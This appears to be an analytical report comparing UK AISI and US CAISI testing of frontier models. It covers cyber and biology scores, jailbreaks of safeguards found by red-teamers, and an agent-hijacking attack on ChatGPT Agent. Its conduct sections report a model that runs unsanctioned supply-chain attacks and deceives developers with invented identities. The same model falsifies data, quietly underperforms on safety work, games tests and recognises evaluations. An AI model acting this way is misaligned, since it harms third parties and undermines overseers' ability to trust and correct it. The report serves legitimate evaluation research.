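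In biology, UK AISI again withheld its results. CAISI reused its LAB-Bench questions and found o1 weaker than the human experts on four of the five sets and about equal to them on tables. When CAISI instead took o1's most frequent answer from 20 attempts, o1 matched the experts on cloning experiments, where it had previously fallen short. CAISI also rewrote 200 of the questions about DNA and protein sequences so that the models had to supply an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice questions had overstated the models' ability, though many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one.

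The institutes broadly agreed that o1 was no better than Sonnet at software and AI development. CAISI scored o1 at 48 and Sonnet at 49 on its machine-learning tasks. UK AISI found that o1 succeeded in 50 percent of attempts at software engineering, compared with 67 percent for Sonnet. At general reasoning, o1 did about as well as o1-preview. On one family of UK AISI tasks, which requires a model to detect when a tool is faulty, o1 scored 24 percent and Sonnet 72 percent. The early version of o1 that was tested had trouble with tools, which may explain much of that gap.

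The British set also included a task with no American counterpart, in which the agent had to make sure that a program would write a certain value to a file after the agent had been shut down, despite an adversary that might interfere. The best model, Sonnet, succeeded in 21 percent of attempts, and o1 in 11 percent. The task measured technical skill under instruction, so it does not show that either model would resist being switched off.

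### How much the scores moved on their own

Because Sonnet served as a comparison model in December, both institutes tested it twice within a few weeks. Its scores changed more than one might expect. On the American machine-learning tasks, its score fell from 57 to 49, and the previous Sonnet's fell from 46 to 30. Between the tests, CAISI had doubled the number of attempts at each task and changed the limits on time and steps. On the British apprentice-level hacking challenges, Sonnet's score rose from 36 to 46 percent, while the number of challenges fell from 14 to 13.

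In each case one institute was testing the same model on nearly the same tasks, and the score moved by 8 to 16 points. A 10-point gap between an American and a British score on different tasks would therefore be very weak evidence of which institute was right. If UK AISI had run CAISI's nine machine-learning tasks with its own agent, or CAISI had run the British hacking challenges, the governments would have learned how far their scores depended on the tester. The 2024 reports contain no such exchange, apart from the shared jailbreak.

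### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. On 23 July the institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only hacking. The way Moonshot hosted the model also restricted which tests the institutes ran, and they reported two.

ExploitBench, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a known weakness in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model must turn that weakness into a working attack. The 41 tasks all use weaknesses from after 2023. A model earns credit for partial progress on 16 measures, from reaching the faulty code to making the target run any code the attacker chooses, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. This last stage, called arbitrary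 code execution, lets an attacker take over the target.

According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, scored 24.4 percent. Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage, full code execution, on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20.

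The other test was "The Last Ones", UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest American models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. Kimi K3's other nine attempts must have ended around step 15 on average, about halfway through. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

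The institutes concluded from the one complete run that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately built a path through it, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform against a well-defended company.

The institutes did not name the leading American models in the comparison, as Shen (2026) noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. They also switched off those models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did nothing to stop it from attempting attacks. The scores therefore compare what the models can do. The gap in what an ordinary criminal could get from each is probably smaller, and Kimi K3 might even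 provide more than the American models.

The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3 is weak at hacking because Moonshot may have trained it on answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Those models block requests for advanced attacks, so Kimi K3 would never have seen good examples. The test results fit this explanation, but they would fit equally well if Kimi K3 were some months behind.

### Did the token limit hold Kimi K3 back?

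Each attempt at the network attack had a limit of 100 million tokens. Some critics objected that this understates Kimi K3's ability, because the model uses many tokens and might have got further with more. They also said that the limit counts text the model rereads at every step, which would leave fewer than 100 million tokens for new text.

The institutes' own work supports the objection. In the Sonnet evaluation, CAISI found that cutting the model's allowance on Cybench from 100 messages to 50 lowered its success rate by less than 1 percent. In the o1 evaluation a month later, o1 kept solving more challenges at message counts where the other models had largely levelled off. A limit that is fair to one model can therefore be tight for another. UK AISI reported in mid-2026, in a post listed among its *Updates on AISI's work*, that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of agents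 and the apparent speed of progress. It also acknowledged in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study of earlier open-weight models, that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what such models can do, because it had not tried to adapt its methods to them.

The nearest thing to a reply is UK AISI's word "slightly", which it wrote before the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out. Other evidence suggests that the token limit is only part of the explanation. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger American model up to step 11 of the network attack and then stalled, so it seems more likely to have been stuck than short of tokens. Kimi K3 produced no full exploits on ExploitBench, which is a large gap for a longer run to close. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in its own tests. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*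 reports that Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but had no verified successes on a harder set of challenges. Irregular has worked with UK AISI on hacking tests before, so this confirmation is not fully independent.

The ranking of the models is probably sound, but the size of the gap between them is less certain. The simplest way to resolve this would be to rerun the network attack with a higher limit. UK AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 on its full set of tasks once Moonshot published the weights, but by late October 2026 its blog listed no such test.

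### When the institutes tested the same model separately

The institutes have also tested two other Chinese models separately. Any disagreement between the institutes is more likely to show in these tests, because they did not have to agree on a common text.

Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. On UK AISI's short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as an American model released five months before it. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because CAISI's combines several kinds of ability and UK AISI's covers only hacking. On the simulated network, UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 did worse than an American model released seven months before it. The two British results therefore differ from each other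 about as much as the British and American estimates do.

Both institutes published results for GLM-5.2 in July 2026. UK AISI put it four months behind on short hacking tasks and just under seven months behind on the simulated network. CAISI found it possibly harder to jailbreak, and harder for outsiders to hijack while it works as an agent, than other Chinese open-weight models (NIST, 2026). CAISI added that anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards anyway. The British study barely addressed safeguards, so the institutes covered partly different topics even without a joint plan.

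### Replication or division of labour?

The 2024 tests were joint in that the two institutes had access to the same model in the same period, advised each other on methods and interpretation, and published together. Each ran its own tests, and they divided the work except for the HarmBench requests and the shared jailbreak.

How the two institutes worked together on Kimi K3 is less clear, because the assessment credits every result to both. The simulated network belongs to UK AISI, and CAISI supplied the charts. One chart places Kimi K3 on a common scale with earlier American and Chinese models, an estimate based only on ExploitBench. This suggests another division of labour but does not prove one.

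Dividing the work helps more when the methods differ, and in 2024 they differed less than the lists of tasks suggest. Both institutes built their agents on the same simple design, and CAISI adapted its hacking and machine-learning tests to Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI had released in April 2024. If that design failed to bring out a model's full ability, both institutes would have underestimated the model. As a mild example, the early o1's trouble with tools affected both American and British results, so neither could serve as a check on the other.

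No published result from one institute corrected an error by the other. The o1 hacking scores come closest to a contradiction, but the difference in tasks is enough to explain them. However, the institutes discussed their findings before publishing, so their joint report would not show whether one had caught a mistake by the other.

### New findings, confirmations and disclosures

The 2024 reports mostly made public test results for Sonnet and o1 that Anthropic and OpenAI had already heard about in private. The scores were mostly close to those of models already on sale. Neither report includes a statement by the developer that a result was new to it.

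Both institutes described the safeguard results for Sonnet as consistent with earlier research on other models, and both relied heavily on known techniques. UK AISI gave CAISI a jailbreak that it had developed privately, but CAISI would have reached the same conclusion without it. One of CAISI's four jailbreaks was a public attack that CAISI used unchanged, and it also drew detailed, helpful answers to at least half of the harmful requests.

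The British biology results are unpublished, so they could be anything from a repeat of CAISI's findings to the most important discovery of either exercise.

Kimi K3's complete run through the simulated network is the strongest candidate for a new finding that depended on the second institute. The four models known to have done this before were all closed, so their developers could still monitor users and withdraw access, but Kimi K3 is open-weight and nobody can withdraw it. ExploitBench alone would have been more reassuring, because the model never produced a full exploit on it. The British simulation showed that such a model can still get through a weakly defended network, which takes persistence and many ordinary steps more than a brilliant exploit. CAISI has not published what other tests it had, so it is unclear whether it would have missed this by itself. By 2026 it could also have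 asked to borrow the British simulation and run it without a British team.

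## Did the two institutes find different weaknesses in safeguards?

In 2025 CAISI and UK AISI found different weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards, mainly because they were looking for different things. CAISI searched for ways to take over an AI agent, while UK AISI tried to get help with biological weapons. Both institutes attacked the same safeguards at Anthropic, but the company hasn't said which institute found which weaknesses. UK AISI is the only government institute credited with a jailbreak in OpenAI's 2026 reports on its new models.

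These findings are better evidence of real discoveries than the 2024 joint reports, because the developers acknowledged the flaws and changed their products in response.

### OpenAI's products in 2025

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that early access helped CAISI learn how the system worked, and that CAISI then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used the flaws to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

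CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the complete attack worked about half the time. The attack required knowledge of both ordinary computer security and AI agents. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, so it probably hadn't known about them.

UK AISI's work at OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. Its team looked for universal jailbreaks against the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the team unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. The team could read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for forbidden content. OpenAI switched off some protections for the tests, including the system that bans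 suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and each time OpenAI strengthened a safeguard, UK AISI attacked it again.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described universal jailbreaks against the monitors, which the team had found by hand and with automated methods. Others described configuration faults in the products that let harmful content in or out unchecked. In response, OpenAI changed the products, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that detect forbidden content.

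UK AISI judged that the safeguards became much stronger over those months. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and developing one would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account before the work was finished. OpenAI also noted that some of the flaws would have been much harder for real attackers to find, because they lack the institute's special access. The number of reports therefore overstates how exposed the products were to ordinary criminals.

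If OpenAI had worked with only one of the institutes, it might have missed either the two takeover flaws or the dozen biological ones. But this benefit came from dividing the work between them, and CAISI might have found many of the same biological flaws if it had spent the summer on them with the same access.

### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for attempts to get forbidden help. The institutes tested them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and kept testing afterwards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives five examples of their findings.

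Hidden instructions could mislead the early classifiers until Anthropic patched the weakness. Disguised requests also got through, so Anthropic improved its detection. The testers found universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defenses, and the company improved its filters. Another universal jailbreak exposed a deeper problem, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that one attack. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published its account in September 2025.

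The access was again unusually deep. Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with design documents and the classifiers' scores in real time. It also told them which vulnerabilities it had already documented, so their findings were more likely to be new to the company.

It is harder to say whether either institute's findings were new to the other, because Anthropic credits most of them to "government red-teamers" without naming an institute. UK AISI may well have built the automated system, since it presented Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method with the same purpose, five months later. The other four findings could have come from either institute or both.

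The two teams also worked together. NIST wrote that CAISI completed its evaluations at both companies "in partnership with" the British institute, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers to a successful collaboration. If only one team found a flaw, the other might just have agreed to work on something else.

### What developers reported in 2026

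In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak of the model's safeguards against its use for hacking. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. Experts at UK AISI took six hours to develop it.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not check whether the final version stopped the attack, because the version it received had a configuration fault. The Decoder found the same admission in the institute's own report. OpenAI had also commissioned outside red-teamers, and it reported that the final safeguards blocked every serious hacking jailbreak it had verified from their work, but it did not say this about the British jailbreak. A second institute could have helped by repeating the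 British attack on the released model, but OpenAI's description of the safeguard tests doesn't mention CAISI.

UK AISI had similar results with the next model. It tested the safeguards against hacking in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Some of the jailbreaks let the model work through long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing attacks, apparently without making it less capable. By the release in July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak UK AISI reported, but the institute expected to find similar ones with more testing. OpenAI again did not mention any American government test of the safeguards.

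OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, names neither institute in its section on safeguards, and OpenAI gave no reason. Either institute may have tested the safeguards privately, so the omission is only weak evidence that neither did. Earlier findings were still useful because OpenAI tested previously reported hacking jailbreaks on the new model, and none produced a successful attack by OpenAI's criteria.

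Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the main case in 2026 of a developer naming CAISI as a tester of safeguards. Three days after the model's release in June, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Claude Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

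Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This praise is secondhand, from a company that wanted its model back on sale. In this case a private company reported the published flaw, and Anthropic credited neither government with finding it.

### How easily does a skilled team find a jailbreak?

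UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested, though the effort required varied widely. For one leading system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique that defeated the safeguards against biological misuse. For another, released six months later, the same task required a new technique and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

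The improvement was uneven. UK AISI found that the strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much work its developer had put into them. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break, and capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. Jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology, the most heavily defended domain. OpenAI reported a similar gap for GPT-5.6, whose monitoring system caught about 95 percent of the biological cases but only 81 percent of the hacking cases in a deliberately difficult set of examples.

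Any competent second team would therefore very likely have found some universal jailbreak in a model of that period, since even seven hours is only one long working day. So a second government's announcement that it has broken a model's safeguards is almost no evidence that the first was careless or lacked some national expertise. It is more informative to ask whether the jailbreak differed from those already known, and whether fixing it made the next one harder to find.

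Serious jailbreaks may be becoming rarer. Four private organizations tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Astra refused about 92 percent of hacking prompts written to defeat earlier models, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous family. But OpenAI found further jailbreaks through its own searches. If serious jailbreaks do become rare, a second team will fail to find them more often, and its successes will be better evidence that it can do something the first team can't.

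### Comparing the lists

The developers' reports credit the institutes with these findings:

| Safeguards tested | CAISI | UK AISI | Known overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, protection against takeover (2025) | Two flaws, combined into one attack | None mentioned | None |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology (2025) | None mentioned | More than a dozen reports | None |
| Anthropic's classifiers (2025) | Five kinds of finding, credited jointly | Five kinds of finding, credited jointly | Unknown |
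| GPT-5.5, hacking (2026) | None mentioned | One universal jailbreak | None |
| GPT-5.6, hacking (2026) | None mentioned | Universal jailbreaks in every round | None |
| Claude Fable 5, hacking (2026) | No flaw mentioned, safeguards judged strong | None mentioned | None |

These lists don't meet the conditions for estimating the number of undiscovered flaws from their overlap. Only the Anthropic tests may have come close, and nobody has published separate lists for those. OpenAI's numbers from 2025 are two American findings and 13 British ones, with no overlap because the institutes were testing for different things. Chapman's formula would therefore give a meaningless estimate of 41 flaws in total, 26 of them still undiscovered.

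Two lists of flaws can also differ by chance. Suppose a product has 50 possible jailbreaks, all equally easy to find, and two identical teams each find five of them. The teams will share no jailbreaks 58 percent of the time. Even if CAISI and UK AISI had tested the same safeguards and each found a few flaws that the other missed, this would not prove that they had different abilities.

The companies also chose what to publish. Anthropic described its list as examples, and both companies wrote mainly about flaws they had fixed or were fixing. A flaw that a company couldn't fix, or considered too dangerous to mention, would probably be missing. The companies also counted flaws differently. OpenAI counted CAISI's two flaws separately although the attack used them together, while one of UK AISI's "vulnerability reports" might cover several related weaknesses.

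The biggest problem is that some flaws matter far more than others. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for rating jailbreaks used for hacking, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do gets a 0, however well it works.

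Anthropic considered the Amazon finding minor because several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the scale is only a draft, but the principle is sound. By these criteria, UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would score high for breadth because it worked on every malicious request, but lower for discoverability as long as the institute kept the technique secret.

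### Would more hours have found the same flaws?

The second institute may have found more flaws only because it added testing time. If so, a developer could get the same benefit by paying its existing testers to work longer. Some evidence supports this explanation. Anthropic observed that outside teams find more complex vulnerabilities through sustained work than in a single evaluation, and UK AISI spent months on OpenAI's biological safeguards.

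The number of hours cannot fully explain this, though. In 2025 OpenAI also arranged more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards, but UK AISI still found more than a dozen problems. That comparison is weak because OpenAI did not say how many hours the institute spent, what the other testers found or whether everyone attacked the same versions.

VentureBeat reported that the research organization FAR.AI tested ChatGPT Agent for 40 hours and found only three partial vulnerabilities. UK AISI needed less than a fifth of that time for the harder of its two biological jailbreaks. But the products, goals and access were probably different, so the comparison is weak evidence of which team was better.

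GPT-5.6 is a better test. Four private organizations had more than a month to attack its safeguards. Like UK AISI, they were looking for universal jailbreaks and could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see how the classifiers reacted. OpenAI also spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years. With the best jailbreak from those searches, the model completed 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks before OpenAI added more protections, and none afterwards. UK AISI often needed only hours to find jailbreaks that left the model's abilities apparently intact.

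UK AISI's quick success alongside all this work suggests that hours alone do not explain the difference. It does not show that the private teams missed what UK AISI found, because they may have found some of the same jailbreaks. OpenAI reported that it had dealt with all of the private teams' findings before the release, but not how many there were or how serious they were. UK AISI may also have tested earlier versions with weaker protections.

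Skill and access are more plausible explanations than nationality for the differences in what testers found. UK AISI had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards for a year, and OpenAI says it gave the institute the exact wording of its policies, but does not mention giving it to the private testers. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own searches used the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and succeeded where four private teams had failed. Those searches also took at least 200,000 GPU-hours, so it is unclear whether access or computing power made the difference. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent depended on an unusual combination of skills that a British or private team could also have had.

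To separate these explanations, a developer could give both institutes the same version of a model, the same access and 100 hours each, and ask them not to share findings. A separate CAISI team would also have to test that version for 200 hours. If the two institutes together found more serious flaws than that team, a second institute would be worth more than extra time. But two American teams with different methods might do just as well, so the experiment would need to include such a pair before anyone could credit the result to a second government.

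## Have British tests shown unsafe model conduct that other tests missed?

British tests have found unsafe conduct that other tests missed in at least one case. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, UK AISI gave the model simulated security puzzles, and in some runs it attacked software projects outside the task. OpenAI's own test of similar conduct had found no attacks, and two private testers of the model did not report any. CAISI may have seen the same behaviour, but it publishes too little for outsiders to know.

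Conduct tests, unlike safeguard evaluations, measure what a model does without being asked. The user gives the model a legitimate task, and the testers watch whether it breaks rules to finish the task or works against the people it is supposed to help.

### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI designed its test after the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attempting a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. In ExploitGym, a model has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text. For some of the hardest problems, OpenAI hid a second string in nearby systems that the model had no permission to attack, such as an internal store of software packages. Breaking into those systems took about as much skill as solving one of the benchmark's easier problems, which made them a tempting shortcut for a model that was stuck.

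OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the planted systems in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 percent of runs. OpenAI's other figures for Sol are 48 percent in the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*; 56 percent in *Path to Astra* (2026); and 59.6 percent in a later run of an updated test. Astra's figure is zero in all of them.

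UK AISI based its test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a setting where earlier attempts had failed and the internet connection seemed to be on by accident. Other language models wrote the response to every command Astra gave, so Astra could not reach any real system.

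In some runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. It invented identities to deceive the software's developers and made useful contributions to win their trust before trying to get the malicious code accepted.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published on 28 September 2026, reports a higher rate of such attacks for Astra than for its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The system card gives Astra's rate as 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent, when the instructions did not mention the internet. When the instructions explicitly ruled it out, Astra still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

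Press accounts of that publication give a different number. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reported a rate for Astra more than twice the system card's 12 percent. *GPT-6 Astra* (ctsd, 2026), an article by a German consultancy, put the rate for Sol at 6.3 percent. The gap between the two Astra figures is too wide for chance, unless the later sample was very small. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the system card came out, so the later figure may come from different scenarios or a broader definition of an attack.

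| | OpenAI's test | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden target | Planted systems close to the assigned one | Outside open-source projects |
| Environment | Working services that OpenAI had set up | Responses written by language models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 6.3%, according to ctsd |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 12%, or 29.2% according to Constantin |
| Astra, internet explicitly ruled out | Not applicable | 0.4% |

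Astra looks far safer than Sol in OpenAI's test results, but more dangerous than Sol in UK AISI's.

### Why the results differ

Both results can be right because each test created a different incentive to misbehave. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, though it says it did not build training exercises around this particular test. Such training could teach a model not to tamper with the systems around a test without teaching it to leave other people's software alone.

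An explicit ban on using the internet also cut the rate of attacks about thirtyfold, which suggests that Astra often treated whatever the instructions didn't forbid as allowed. But when UK AISI read the model's written reasoning in a subset of runs that were more likely to produce the behaviour, it found that Astra had considered the limits of its task in every one. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Vague instructions can't fully explain the attacks, since OpenAI's test relied on the model to work out for itself that the planted systems were off limits.

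The tests also differed in how hard it was to misbehave. In OpenAI's test, an attack on the planted systems worked only if the model found and exploited a weakness. In the British simulation, a language model generated the results of each action, so even a clumsy plan might have received an encouraging response.

The most serious objection to the British result is that Astra may have known it was in a simulation. It frequently considered this possibility in its reasoning, and it sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the 12 percent figure is much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. UK AISI raised this objection itself, but also gave a reason not to rely on it, because in earlier incidents models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated and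 then acted against real targets.

The same doubt applies to OpenAI's result of zero. In that test, Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the task was impossible on purpose. A model may behave better than usual when its reasoning treats a task as a trap, and worse when it treats the situation as unreal. Suspicion could therefore have made Astra look safer than it is in OpenAI's test and more dangerous than it is in the other.

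A rate of zero is also weaker evidence when there are fewer runs. No attacks in 300 runs, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of 1 percent. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its tests does not prove the model is reliable elsewhere.

Both tests ran without the safeguards against hacking that customers' versions have, so neither reflects ordinary use. To see more typical behavior, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had each model produce the next step. It flagged serious misconduct by Astra in 34 of them and by Sol in 73. Astra may well behave better than Sol in everyday work but worse in the rare situation that UK AISI simulated.

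### What the other testers looked for

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days of access to a near-final version of Astra and used six simulated environments to look for strategic deception and sabotage. In one, a research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the instructions described the harm inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs.

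Apollo did not consider these low rates substantial evidence in either direction, because it had little time and Astra often wrote that it was being tested. At the highest reasoning setting, it did so in about half of the samples. The system card mentions no attacks on outside software in Apollo's tests, and none of the results it describes come from a comparable situation.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers only hacking ability. The company found that Astra could solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, so they were poorly suited to showing whether Astra would attack outside projects. Neither private tester can be said to have missed this behaviour, because both were testing for other things.

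OpenAI had tested for similar conduct and reported zero cases, so the British result is the best candidate so far for a discovery that depended on a second evaluator. OpenAI has not said that the result was new to it. It knew that its models could exceed their instructions. In one of its own tests, Astra looked for a way around a warning or an access restriction in 19 percent of runs. CyberScoop reported in August 2026 that OpenAI said UK AISI and Irregular had both recently told the company about models going beyond the limits of their tests. Before the British test, OpenAI probably did not know that Astra would still attack outside projects despite its perfect score on the planted systems.

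OpenAI made the finding public in the system card on 3 September, more than three weeks before UK AISI published its own post. But the launch announcement, which was much shorter than the system card, did not mention the British result. It presented Astra as OpenAI's most aligned model, meaning the one most likely to act as people intend, and cited the 0 percent figure as evidence.

UK AISI's advantage here seems to have been experience. Two months earlier, it had seen agents take unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one of its tests, so it had a strong reason to look for this behaviour in the next model. An American institute or a private company with the same experience could have built the same test.

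### Would models sabotage safety research?

UK AISI also tests whether a model working as a researcher inside an AI company would undermine AI safety research. Developers increasingly give models this work, and a model that quietly did it badly could make later models less safe.

AI Tech Connect reports that an early version of the test used 270 scenarios. It tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. The models worked on eight real research codebases that the institute had rewritten to look like internal Anthropic projects, while another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, simulated the results of their commands. Using one Claude model to simulate the test environment for others is a weakness, as is using a model to grade related models. In April 2026, UK AISI published an update of the method for newer models.

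The institute's sabotage tests of Astra found no unprompted sabotage and very few refusals to help with safety research. These results are evidence against frequent sabotage, but they don't rule out rare cases. If Astra sabotaged research as rarely as it falsified labels in Apollo's test, there would be a 43 percent chance of seeing no sabotage in 500 runs.

Two months after the release, OpenAI found that Astra had been quietly underperforming on the company's own safety research tasks, such as red-teaming, and that its monitors had mostly missed this, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*. UK AISI had not reported this behaviour. Its test may not have covered it, since doing a task badly on purpose is different from destroying someone's work. The institute had warned that it tested only a small range of undesirable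 behaviour.

Testers often read a model's written reasoning to judge its intentions, which works less well if the model can choose what that reasoning shows. UK AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for Sol. OpenAI's tests also found a large increase, from 16 percent for Sol to 61 percent for Astra on passages of moderate length. This increase makes every reassuring conduct result for Astra a little less reliable.

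### Cheating in evaluations

A model cheats when it gets credit for a task in a way the testers did not intend. Cheating is unsafe conduct in itself, and it also distorts capability scores. UK AISI found in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, which shows how common the problem is. Testers outside Britain have noticed it too.

OpenAI's system card contains several examples. In a biology test, a model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of Astra worked out from a label in the test's software that exactly one would. OpenAI has since retired the test, partly for this reason. The company also used a version of ExploitGym that blocks software downloads during a run, which makes some kinds of cheating harder.

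Whether something counts as cheating can depend on the test's rules. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to build an attack from the weakness it was given, then recalled a different known weakness and used it to take over the target. ExploitBench gave full credit, and OpenAI warned that such recall may have inflated the score. ExploitGym would have counted the same run as a failure, because a judge checks that the attack used the intended weakness. Two institutes using different rules could therefore report different rates of cheating and levels of skill for the same behaviour.

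Any evaluator who reads the records of a model's runs can find this kind of conduct. A second institute that reads them is most useful when the first relied on automatic scores.

### CAISI's unpublished tests

The evidence doesn't show that the United States failed to find the attacks by Astra that Britain found, because CAISI has published few of its more than 40 evaluations. OpenAI's system card describes no American government test of Astra's conduct, but the company chose what to include. According to a blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), the American government was among the model's first testers. If so, CAISI may have looked for attacks on outside software and found none, found them and told only OpenAI, or tested for something else.

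When an institute rarely publishes, its silence is almost no evidence about which of these happened. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that CAISI found the attacks, and CAISI publishes one in 20 of its findings. Hearing nothing should lower the outsider's estimate only to about 49 percent. If CAISI published nine in ten, the estimate should fall to about 9 percent.

A count of the two institutes' published findings mostly measures how willing each is to publish. It leaves out both the discoveries that CAISI reports privately and the dangers that it overlooks. Britain's record is more open but also incomplete, because it lacks unpublished biology results from 2024.

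OpenAI could settle the matter for Astra, since it knows what each government told it and when. CAISI could also publish more about conduct without much risk. Knowing that a model attacked outside projects in 12 percent of simulations would help a criminal very little, whereas the details of a jailbreak or a biological weapons test might help. There is a better case for keeping the exact scenarios private, because future models might learn to recognise them, but that does not apply to a dated list of the kinds of conduct CAISI tests for, with the number of runs and the rates. The list alone would show whether CAISI had looked for supply-chain attacks before UK AISI reported them.

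## Do governments with different expertise test for different risks?

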